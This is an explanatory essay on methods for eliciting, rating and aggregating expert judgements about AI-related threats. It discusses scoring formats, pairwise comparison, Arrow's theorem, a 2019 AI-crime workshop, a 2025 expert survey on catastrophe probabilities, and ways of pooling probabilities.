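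A protected minority list goes further by letting each expert keep one threat that the vote would remove, if they write half a page on how the harm would come about, what evidence there is, and what would change their mind. These threats appear beside the main list, unranked, with the number of votes each received. Khodyakov and colleagues describe a variant of the method, the dissensus Delphi, that is designed to find disagreement, and they consider it as useful to know where a diverse panel disagrees as where it agrees.

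Some of the rescued threats will be mistaken, and an expert with a stake in one company might use the slot to embarrass a rival. The half page makes both easier to spot, and an outside specialist can comment on it before publication. A bad entry on a separate, unranked list wastes only a few minutes of the reader's time. The facilitator should also keep the threats that nobody rescued, with their votes and the reasons for dropping them, so that a later panel can bring one back if new evidence turns up.

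## Rating and ranking the merged threats

Once the list is settled, the panel has to assess the threats on it. The facilitator can ask the experts to rate each threat on a scale, rank all the threats, sort them into a fixed grid, or compare them two at a time. These formats differ in how much work they require of the experts, what can be learned from the answers, and how easily one person can skew the result.

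### Four ways to ask

Scoring each threat on a point scale is the quickest method. Eight threats need eight scores, and an expert can give two threats the same score or rate all eight as minor. But people use scales differently, so one expert's five may mean the same as another's three.

A long scale also gives a single expert a lot of influence over the average. Suppose four of five experts give a threat 10 out of 100 and the fifth gives it 100. The average is 28. If all five give a second threat 20, the first ranks above it, although four of the five consider the second twice as serious. Tsyganok and colleagues, who describe this problem in their Kyiv paper, conclude that the length of the scale should fit the number of experts. But a short scale only reduces the problem. On a 7-point scale, four ones and a seven average 2.2, which still ranks above a threat that everyone scored at two,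 though not one that everyone scored at three. The median is a better defence, because it stays at 10 in the first case and at one in the second.

A full ranking removes the problem of different scales, since every expert fills the same places. It shows the order of the threats but not the distance between them, so the first threat may be slightly worse than the second or a hundred times worse. Ranking is also tiring, and Tsyganok (2013), in *Providing sufficient strict individual rankings' consistency level while group decision-making with feedback*, puts the limit at about seven objects because people can't analyse more than that at once. An expert can also cheat by putting the strongest rival of a favourite threat last.

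In a fixed grid, the expert places each threat in a square on a board whose columns run from least to most serious. The board has few squares at the ends and many in the middle, so experts don't spend time making fine distinctions between mid-ranked threats, where comparisons are least reliable. Every expert also has to spread their judgements equally, which stops an alarmed expert from outweighing a calm one. But the grid doesn't show how serious an expert thinks the threats are overall, so someone who considers them all trivial could hand in the same grid as someone who expects them all to be catastrophic.

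Pairwise comparison gives the most information, because the expert states how many times larger one threat is than another. It also takes the most work, because it requires 28 comparisons for eight threats and 276 for 24.

| Format | Work for eight threats | What the answers reveal | How an expert can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 8 scores | Rough size, including ties | Give a favourite the maximum and its rivals the minimum |
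| Full ranking | One order of 8 | Order only | Put the strongest rival last |
| Fixed grid | 8 placements | Order in broad steps | Put a favourite in the top column, at the cost of a scarce square |
| Pairwise comparison | 28 comparisons, or as few as 7 | Ratios, and whether the expert contradicts themselves | Inflate every comparison that involves the favourite |

The formats can also be combined. A panel could score the whole list on a short scale, then compare in pairs only the threats close to a cut-off, which means just 10 pairs if there are five such threats.

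### Pairwise comparison step by step

Suppose an expert judges threat A to be twice as important as B, B three times as important as C, and A six times as important as C. The facilitator enters these ratios in a grid, with the reciprocal of each ratio in the opposite cell. The geometric mean of each row (for three numbers, the cube root of their product) gives the relative importance of each threat. Dividing each mean by the total of the means gives weights that add up to 1.

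| | A | B | C | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.3 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.1 |

These answers are consistent, which means that for any three threats the direct comparison equals the one implied by the other two. If $a_{ij}$ is the number of times that threat $i$ outweighs threat $j$, then

$$a_{ij} \times a_{jk} = a_{ik}$$

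The three answers are consistent here because $2 \times 3 = 6$, but real experts' answers rarely are. If the expert had rated A at only four times C, the answers would contradict one another, and the geometric means would give weights of about 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12.

Those weights are a compromise between three possible readings of the expert's answers. Each pair of comparisons gives one reading, because any two of the three are enough to determine all the weights.

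| Comparisons used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| A with B, A with C | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| A with C, B with C | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Taking the geometric mean of each column and rescaling gives 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12 again. Tsyganok, Kadenko and colleagues build a procedure on this idea in *A Method with Feedback for Aggregation of Group Incomplete Pair-Wise Comparisons* (2017). Their software goes through every minimum set of comparisons that links all the threats, calculates the weights from each set, and measures how much the weights vary between sets. If an expert is perfectly consistent, every set gives the same weights. For eight threats there are $8^6$, or 262,144, such sets per expert, which a computer can easily process.

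The same procedure can handle incomplete comparisons. Eight threats need only seven comparisons, as long as these link all eight, and different people can make them. Tsyganok, Kadenko and colleagues describe an extreme case in which three experts judge four objects. One expert compares only objects 1 and 2, another only 2 and 3, and the third only 3 and 4. These comparisons are enough to weight all four objects, but nobody has checked anybody else's answer, so one careless ratio distorts every weight further down the chain.

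A sensible study would therefore ask for more than the minimum number of comparisons. If each of eight threats is compared with three others, every expert makes 12 comparisons, or 108 for a panel of nine. The Kyiv researchers rejected pairwise comparison as too laborious, but with this version each expert would have made 12 judgements instead of giving eight scores. The researchers also recommend letting experts skip any comparison for which they have a conflict of interest or know too little, which is possible with a method that accepts incomplete answers.

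### How much contradiction to accept

The facilitator needs a threshold for deciding when an expert's answers are too contradictory to use. The best-known one comes from Thomas Saaty, who popularised pairwise comparison. His consistency ratio divides the amount of contradiction in an expert's answers by the average amount in random answers, and he suggested asking the expert to reconsider if the ratio exceeds about 0.1. The expert who put A at four times C passes easily, with a ratio of about 0.02. An expert who put A at twice B and twice C, but B at three times C, would narrowly fail.

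The thresholds that Tsyganok, Olenko and colleagues (2024) propose depend instead on how much error a study can tolerate. This is more useful than one fixed limit. A government dividing a budget among threats needs accurate weights, while a researcher who only wants to know which threats belong near the top can accept much rougher ones. They also advise against pushing experts to full consistency, since the extra effort makes the exercise less effective. Experts pressed to remove a contradiction may change whichever answer is easiest to change.

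Experts can also each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with one another. For rankings, agreement between experts is often measured with Kendall's W. A consistent expert can be wrong or dishonest, too. Suppose the expert in the first example wants to promote C and multiplies its importance by ten in every comparison. The answers remain perfectly consistent, but C's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.53. Combining the panel's ratios with a geometric mean limits the effect of such exaggeration. On a panel of nine, one expert's tenfold exaggeration multiplies the group's ratio by $10^{1/9}$, an increase of 29%.

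The 2017 method makes cheating easier because experts may choose a finer or coarser scale for each comparison, and the software gives answers on finer scales more weight, on the assumption that people who know more will make finer distinctions. The weight grows with the logarithm of the number of grades, so an answer on an eight-grade scale counts three times as much as one on a two-grade scale. Overconfident people will also tend to choose fine scales, and anyone who wants more influence can choose one deliberately.

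### A workshop on AI-enabled crime

University College London used the fixed grid in February 2019, at a two-day workshop on crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. The 31 delegates were 14 academics, 10 people from public bodies such as the police and the Home Office, and seven from companies. The organisers published the results in *AI-enabled future crime* (2020).

The delegates worked in groups of four to six, each with a mixture of backgrounds. The organisers supplied a set of possible crimes on sticky notes, and the groups could add their own. Each group filled in four grids:

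- harm to victims or society
- criminal profit, which covered any aim the criminal might have, including terror
- achievability
- defeatability, on which a high score meant that the crime was hard to stop

A grid had 16 squares, in columns of one, two, three, four, three, two and one, which the organisers scored from −3 to +3. They then merged crimes that were nearly the same, averaged the groups' scores, and rescaled each dimension so that all four had the same average and spread. That left 18 crimes, by the paper's count, although it goes on to describe 20. The severity of each was

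$$\min[\text{achievability} + \text{defeatability},\ \text{harm} + \text{profit}]$$

The first sum represents the chance that the crime succeeds, and the second represents how bad it would be. The ranking uses the smaller of the two, so a crime must score well on both to rank highly. Suppose one crime has sums of 2 and −1, and another has 0.5 and 0.5. Adding the sums would put both crimes at 1. Taking the minimum puts the second clearly ahead, as it should, because an easy crime that does little damage is not much of a worry. Multiplying the sums, as one would multiply a probability by the size of a loss, wouldn't work because a crime that was both difficult and harmless would have two negative sums, and their product would be positive.

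The formula double-counts deaths from terrorism, as harm and as profit, because a terrorist's aim is to cause harm. The organisers admitted that profit and harm mean different things for terrorism and embezzlement, and that they didn't know how to weight the four dimensions.

The number of delegates also makes the results look firmer than they are. Each group placed its notes jointly, so each average rests on at most five or six group judgements rather than 31 individual ones. (The paper's text refers to six groups, but the caption to its main chart refers to five.) Each square could hold only one note, so no group could fit all 18 crimes into its 16-square grid, and some averages must rest on fewer groups than others.

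Impersonation by fake audio or video ranked first. Five other crimes were also in the high category: driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each victim, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. The organisers sorted the crimes into eight levels and advised readers to treat those on the same level as about equally worrying. This was a good decision, since a strict order from 1 to 18 would have suggested more precision than so few groups could provide.

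### What happened to the crimes

Impersonation has become a serious crime. In 2024, fraudsters used deepfakes of executives on a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into transferring $25 million. Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* recounts a Reuters story about a larger theft, from the Italian private bank Fideuram. The bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company, then a call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer. The chairman ordered transfers of €95 million, and the authorities have recovered about €53 million of it.

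Police figures also support this. According to the City of London Police, fraud reports in which victims named AI as a factor rose from 193 in the 2024–25 financial year to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Some of the increase may be because victims have become quicker to suspect AI.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) allows a rough comparison of several of the workshop's crimes. It counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

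| Workshop's crime | Workshop's category | Nearest type in the FBI's figures | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio or video impersonation | High | Investment fraud | 4,356 | 632.0 |
| Audio or video impersonation | High | Business email compromise | 135 | 30.3 |
| Tailored phishing | High | Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 10.3 |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | Extortion | 1,764 | 2.9 |
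| Stalking | Low | Harassment and stalking | 763 | 1.4 |
| Forgery of art or music | Low | Copyright and counterfeiting | 63 | 10.1 |

Only part of the investment fraud involves impersonation. Some criminals use faked videos of celebrities, while others use AI to run thousands of different conversations with victims at once.

Complaints probably undercount the use of AI in phishing and blackmail, so they are weak evidence that the workshop overrated these threats. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a well-written phishing email looks like any other email. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. The 803 complaints are 0.4% of all phishing complaints, and it would be surprising if AI had helped to write so few of the messages.

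The low-ranked crimes are harder to dismiss than the workshop suggested. AI-related complaints about harassment and stalking were nearly as common as those about phishing. The delegates had rated the harm from stalking low because it affects one person at a time, although the organisers acknowledged that it can be extremely damaging. Losses from counterfeiting were almost as large as those from phishing, but they came from only 63 complaints, so one or two large cases could account for most of the total.

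Driverless vehicles are the clearest example of a high-ranked crime that has yet to appear. CNN's *Terrorist Attacks by Vehicle Fast Facts* (2026) has three entries since the workshop, most recently an attack in Berlin in July 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions a driverless vehicle. Eight of its 18 entries since 2006 are from 2017, so the delegates judged the threats soon after an unusually large number of attacks. That may have made vehicles seem more urgent than they would have in another year. However, the workshop looked up to 15 years ahead, so the forecast runs until 2034.

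The FBI has no separate categories for fake news or attacks on AI-controlled systems, so its figures can't be used to judge either. Even for fraud and blackmail, systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crimes remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The evidence supports the workshop's first choice but is too uneven to test the order of the rest.

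### Turning many ratings into one

A study also needs a rule for combining the ratings, and reasonable rules can give different results. In this invented example, five experts score three threats from 0 to 10.

| Expert | Threat A | Threat B | Threat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | **26** | 22 | 25 |
| Mean | **5.2** | 4.4 | 5.0 |
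| Median | 4 | **6** | 5 |
| Borda count | 4 | 5 | **6** |

A Borda count uses only the order of each expert's scores. With three threats, an expert's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Threat A wins on the sum and the mean because two experts are extremely worried about it. B has the highest median because three of the five experts gave it a six, which makes its median six however low the other two scores are. C wins the Borda count because only one expert ranked it last.

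Each of these winners is defensible. If the two experts who gave A a 10 are the only ones who understand it, the mean is the best of these rules because it reflects their high scores. If they are exaggerating, the median is safer. The Borda count suits a panel whose members use the scale in very different ways, but it treats a one-point gap the same as a nine-point gap. The facilitator should choose the rule before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterwards would make it possible to pick the winner.

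The sum and the mean rank threats in the same order when every expert scores every threat, but they can differ when someone leaves a blank, because the sum in effect counts a blank as a zero. If experts 4 and 5 decline to score A because they can't judge it, its sum falls to 24, behind C, while its mean rises to 8. Tsyganok and colleagues added up points in Kyiv and recommend allowing experts to skip any score in future. A study that follows this advice has to rank threats by the mean instead of the sum, or those that only specialists can judge will rank too low. It should also print the number of scores behind each mean, because a single unusual score can change an average of three considerably.

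### What Arrow's theorem implies

Experts' rankings can't always be combined by majority vote. Suppose three experts rank three threats as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't produce an overall ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule fully escapes this kind of trouble. Suppose there are at least three threats, and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. It would be reasonable to ask for three things:

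1. If every expert puts A above B, the group does too.
2. The group's order of A and B depends only on how the experts order those two, whatever they think of C.
3. No single expert's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all three conditions.

The Borda count violates the second one. Suppose three experts rank the threats A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with seven points, A has six and C has two. If the facilitator deletes C because it came last, A beats B by three points to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. A vote that removes a minor threat before the ranking can therefore change which threat comes first.

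The count also rewards experts for ranking threats dishonestly. With C back on the list, two of the three experts who prefer A could falsely rank B as the least important threat. B would then drop to five points, and A would win with six.

Rankings can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem, but a group ranking partly reflects the rule and the list, so a study has to show how much. The theorem doesn't cover means and medians of scores, because a score contains more than an order. If threat A averages 5.2 and threat B averages 4.4, deleting threat C changes neither average, provided the experts would have given the same scores without C in front of them. People often judge items against those around them, so a terrifying new entry could make everything else look milder. In a fixed grid, each threat's placement depends on the others, because putting one threat in a square leaves less room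 for the rest.

### Testing the Kyiv table

One expert's rating can change the order of threats in the Kyiv table. The eight threats received 47, 45, 42, 38, 36, 35, 34 and 31 points. Employment was fourth, with 38. If one expert had given it three points fewer, it would have tied for fifth with dangerous experiments, at 35. An expert could easily lower a rating that much, such as from five to two on the 7-point scale, after reading one persuasive article.

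Whether a threat meets the 10% threshold also depends on the length of the list. A ninth threat scoring 31 would raise the total from 308 to 339 and cut the eighth threat's share from 10.1% to 9.1%, even if nobody rated the eighth threat any lower. If the ninth threat scored 33, the seventh would also fall below 10%. Splitting an existing entry during merging would be enough to create a ninth threat.

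The most useful check is to leave out each expert in turn and recalculate. The Kyiv paper doesn't give individual scores, but its totals limit how much the ranking could change. If all nine experts scored every threat, each can have added at most six points to the gap between two threats, by giving one a seven and the other a one. Removing one expert could therefore reverse the order of two threats only if they are less than six points apart. Thirteen of the 28 pairs are that close, and one more pair, exactly six points apart, could become tied.

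The other 14 pairs would have kept their order whichever expert had been missing, so some of the ranking holds up well. The right to kill and disinformation would still have finished above the last five threats, and loss of creativity above the last three. It would be fairer to present the top three threats as one group and the bottom three as another, with employment and easier identification in between. This check covers only the loss of one of these nine experts, and a different panel might have produced an entirely different table.

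A facilitator who has the individual scores can also draw nine experts at random from the panel, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculate the ranking from their scores. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much each threat's rank varies. If employment ranks between third and seventh in most of the draws, the report should print that range beside its rank.

The facilitator can just as easily change the rule, recalculating the ranking with the mean, the median and the Borda count and marking any threat that moves by more than a place or two. Nobody can do this for Kyiv, because the medians and each expert's order can't be worked out from the totals alone. Publishing the 72 scores without names would have solved the problem and taken up very little space.

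Regrouping takes more care. On the Kyiv list, loss of creativity (42 points) and forecasting errors (34 points) could both count as over-reliance on AI. Adding their shares gives 24.7%, which would make over-reliance the largest threat by far. But the panel might have given a single combined entry about 42 points, leaving it in third place. Only the experts can settle which is right, so the facilitator should have them score a few combined entries alongside the separate ones while the panel is still available.

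## Estimating probabilities of harm and weighting the experts

In the Kyiv table, giving AI the right to kill ranks first, with 15.3% of the points. This share is not a probability, because the nine experts could have given the same scores whether they thought all eight threats were nearly certain or all eight were very unlikely.

Probabilities help show how much larger one threat is than another, as well as their order. If a threat has a 2% chance of costing $50 billion within five years, the expected loss is $1 billion, which a government can compare with the price of a countermeasure. It can also compare the threat with dangers in other fields. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that aircraft failures which prevent continued safe flight must happen less than once in a billion flying hours. A ranking of failures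 couldn't show whether an aircraft meets that rule. Numerical estimates also make mistakes easier to see. If a panel predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays the same, the panel was wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm fits almost any outcome.

But a single probability can hide how little the experts know. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) complain that many risk assessments give one figure without the plausible range or the assumptions behind it. If two experts both say 10%, one who would accept anything from 8% to 12% knows much more than one who would accept anything from 0.1% to 60%.

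### Twenty-four threats, 100 points each

The largest study to put probabilities on a list of AI threats, by Saeri and colleagues, asked 272 experts about 24 ready-made threats. The experts answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and saw the panel's earlier answers and comments before the second and third. For each threat in their own field (34 to 163 experts per threat), they spread 100 points over five levels of severity, once for a world without extra countermeasures and once for a world with them. Putting 20 points on the top level meant a 20% chance of a catastrophe by late 2030.

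The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained leak of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Leak affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Leak affecting up to 1 million people |
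| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Leak affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The researchers emailed people from a database, asked panellists to nominate colleagues, used their professional networks, and put up a public form on which experts could volunteer. They could track only the first two routes, through which they invited 826 people and 163 (20%) responded. The other 109 panellists (40% of the total) therefore seem to have come through the networks or the form. The response rates for those routes are unknown, and volunteers may be more worried about AI than experts who had to be asked. Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

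Assuming nothing changes, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 threats. The table lists the five threats with the highest mean severity.

| Threat | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
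| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals show how much the averages might have differed with other experts of the same kind, but they don't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group. The interval for false information starts below 10%, so even its place among the 18 could depend on which experts answered.

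These are not the five threats with the highest chance of catastrophe. AI systems pursuing their own goals had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above the chance for false information, but a lower mean severity. The two measures can rank threats differently because the mean counts every step on the severity scale equally. Suppose an expert splits the points for one threat evenly between negligible and catastrophic, and puts all the points for another on substantial. Both threats have a mean severity of 3, although only the first could kill a million people. The probabilities are therefore more useful than the means to readers who care most about the worst outcomes.

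Countermeasures lowered the mean severity of every threat, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five threats still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: the three in the table with 11% or 12%, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The largest falls, of eight to ten percentage points, were for threats that had started high. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations: the experts may have thought those threats easier to reduce, they may have known of countermeasures already under way, or the high figures may have had more room to fall. The study can't separate these explanations. Nor does a large fall prove that a countermeasure works, since nobody asked the experts about any particular one.

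### The top three concerns

The panel looks far less united on a simpler question. Every expert, whatever their field, could pick up to three of the 24 threats as the most concerning. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of a shared reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If everyone had picked three threats at random, each threat would have been picked by about 12.5%. The top choice got only about twice that share, and nearly three-quarters of the panel did not pick it.

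Some of the scatter comes from how the list divides threats. Disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality overlap, and an expert worried about lies online could pick either or both. As a single entry, they would have got between 22.1%, if the same people picked both, and 43.7%, if nobody picked both. The combined threat would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks unless most of those who picked one of the two also picked the other.

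The picks and the probabilities also measure different things. An expert can give a threat a 20% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about three others. The scattered picks are useful to someone dividing a budget because they show that the panel agreed on no clear first priority.

### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

A threat reached the top level if it passed the threshold for any of the ten kinds of harm. Some of these thresholds are much easier to reach than others. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, while a million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in living memory. A panellist could therefore have assigned points to the top level for a purely financial loss, although headlines about "catastrophic" AI risk suggest mass death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent, and that a permanent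 authoritarian takeover might belong with 100 million deaths. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move individual threats across the 10% line.

The estimates also depend on whether losses are added up over the five years. In a comment on false information, one panellist wrote that worldwide scam losses were "well above the catastrophic $20B level". The scale has no such level, so the panellist had presumably divided $100 billion by five. The panellist also doubted that anyone could keep the five-year total below $100 billion. On that reading, steady losses from ordinary fraud can add up to a catastrophe. An expert who was thinking of one huge event would have given a much lower probability. The comment also mixes two threats, because the list had a separate entry for fraud and scams and defined false information as something that AI systems spread inadvertently.

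Another panellist, writing about the loss of a shared reality, counted the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements over Covid among the harms. AI caused at most a small part of any of these. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study on an internet forum, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, raised the same problem. Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they hardly changed, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might associate it with every danger only because it is becoming part of everything.

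This is a strong criticism, and the study's results can't rule it out. The experts estimated the probabilities of harm with and without extra countermeasures, but not in a world without AI. A future study could ask a random half of the panel for the chance of, say, a $100 billion loss from fraud of any kind, and the other half for the chance of such a loss that would not have happened without AI. If the two halves gave similar answers, the experts would probably be rating the risk of fraud in general rather than the risk added by AI.

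The 100-point format may also have raised the lowest figures. With five boxes to fill, people may put a few points in each to avoid ruling anything out. One panellist called a catastrophe from toxic content alone unlikely but kept "a small tail risk". Five points may feel like a token amount, but they represent a one-in-twenty chance. Even with countermeasures, the panel's estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 threats, including exposure to toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups than for others. Asking the experts separately whether the chance is nearer to one in ten, one in a thousand or one in a million would show whether they believe it is as high as 5%.

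### Why the percentages can't be added

The chances for the 18 threats add up to at least 180%, so they can't be the chances of separate catastrophes that exclude one another. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

or 85%. But they are not independent, because a single event can count under several overlapping entries. If every catastrophe on the list were part of the same event, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The panel's answers are therefore compatible with anything from 21.5% to near certainty. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a combined probability, because they didn't ask for one and expect catastrophes to be correlated. One extra question, about the chance of at least one catastrophe from any of the 24 threats, would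 have filled the gap.

The project's website makes the figures easier to misread. A chart on MIT's *Severity & Concern* page describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but every expert spread points across the levels instead of choosing one. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average of all the experts' probabilities of catastrophe. A reader could easily conclude instead that about a fifth of the experts predict a catastrophe and the rest do not.

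The summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, claims that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That is about 2% a year, which few engineers would accept for a dam or a reactor. But in the paper, Saeri and colleagues support the claim with guidelines from two American agencies that manage dams, where engineers can inspect the structure and count past failures. They describe their own percentages as summaries of expert belief, not frequencies that anyone has checked, and 10% as merely a convenient line for comparison. Those cautions are right, and they greatly weaken the comparison with dams.

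### Specialists and forecasters

The panellists were specialists in AI risk, and nobody had tested them as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues concede that in long-range studies, specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts, but they argue that only specialists know enough to tell 24 technical threats apart. That is a good reason to trust the panel's comparisons between threats, but not the probabilities themselves, which could all be five times too high even if the panel put the threats in the right order.

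Their other reply is that the panel's estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That allows a tenfold difference, so a forecast of 2.2% would still agree with the panel's 21.5%. The question they cite from the platform Metaculus also used different thresholds, of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those were for catastrophes with at least 800 million deaths. The gap between the specialists and the forecasters could therefore be a real disagreement or mostly a difference in definitions, and finding out would require asking both groups identical questions.

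### Splitting one threat into steps

An expert who puts 21 points on "catastrophic" has to weigh attackers, defences, luck and damage all at once, and nobody else can see how. The alternative is to split the threat into steps and ask about each. Murray and colleagues do this in a method for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They calculate the yearly damage from one kind of attack as

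$$\text{damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2) \times \dots$$

The bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance that the second step works once the first has worked.

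Suppose 100 criminal groups each try 20 attacks a year, every attack has five steps with a 50% chance each, and a successful attack costs the victim $1 million. The chance that an attack succeeds is $0.5^5$, or about 3%, so roughly 62 of the 2,000 attempts succeed and the damage is about $62 million. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the damage rises to about $156 million, two and a half times as much. An expert who estimates 60% for each step when the true chance is 50% will overstate the damage by the same factor.

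The researchers collect the estimates with the IDEA protocol, and each expert also states how confident they are that the truth lies between their lower and upper bounds. Each question refers to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems. For example, an expert might estimate the chance that a criminal group could write a certain piece of malicious software with the help of an AI system that can solve a given task but nothing harder. When a new model comes out, the researchers can use its benchmark score to look up an estimate the experts have already made. Once models solve the whole benchmark, this no longer works, and the experts have to start again with a harder one.

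Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried the method on nine kinds of cyberattack. They invited 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed worked on only one of the attacks, ransomware against small companies. Even for that attack, each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, with a range and a reason for every estimate. A full exercise can take a month of part-time work, so no panel could assess all 24 threats this way.

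The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit, but researchers can also use the finding to see where more data would help most. Smaller questions also make mistakes easier to catch. As a test, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a draft that they sent to an expert for review, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. A test with one reviewer proves little, but any facilitator could repeat it.

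Splitting questions more finely also has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues note that an expert asked whether a foreign government could break into a network can draw on everything they know about past break-ins, while a question that lists particular ways in will miss others. Two experts may also imagine different methods for the same small step, and combining their answers may describe an attack that neither believes in. To reduce this problem, the researchers' simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time, with each expert equally likely to be chosen.

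Several simplifications probably make the totals too low. The model gives no probability to routes it leaves out, ignores that easier attacks may attract more attackers, and underestimates rare but enormous losses. But it also assumes that criminals can use an AI model's full capabilities without any safeguards, which pushes the totals up. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, and they do not claim that the method suits slow, diffuse harms such as job losses. It is best suited to a few top-ranked threats with an identifiable attacker and a clear sequence of events.

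### Three ways to pool probabilities

Whether the experts estimate a whole threat or one step of it, someone has to combine their answers into one figure. In this invented example, five experts estimate the chance of the same $100 billion loss.

| Expert | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 70% | 2.33 |

The mean is 22% and the median is 10%. A third rule uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The facilitator converts each probability $p_i$ to odds, takes their geometric mean, and converts the result back:

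$$O = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n} \qquad p = \frac{O}{1+O}$$

Here $O$ is 0.0257, so the pooled probability is 2.5%. The same expert opinions give an expected loss of $22 billion under the first rule, $10 billion under the second and $2.5 billion under the third.

The mean is correct if one of the five experts is right and nobody knows which, because each then has a one-in-five chance of being right and the chance of the loss equals the mean, 22%. But the mean hardly responds to differences between small probabilities. If the first expert changed their answer from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold increase, the mean would rise only from 22.0% to 22.2%.

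The geometric mean of odds would rise from 2.5% to 6.1%, because it treats a move from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 as about as large as a move from one in 100 to one in ten. That makes sense when the experts have different evidence and can tell such small chances apart, but few people can tell them apart for an event that has never happened. The rule also fails if anyone answers 0%, because the pooled figure is then zero whatever the others answer. The facilitator would have to replace the zero with a small number, and that choice could determine the result.

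One alarmist, or one person who answers 0%, has little effect on the median. But when a panel splits into two camps, one extra member on either side can move the median from one camp to the other. For threats with no track record, a facilitator should probably report both the median and the mean, along with the full spread of answers. The choice between the two hardly matters when they are close, but a large gap between them is more important for readers to know about than either number.

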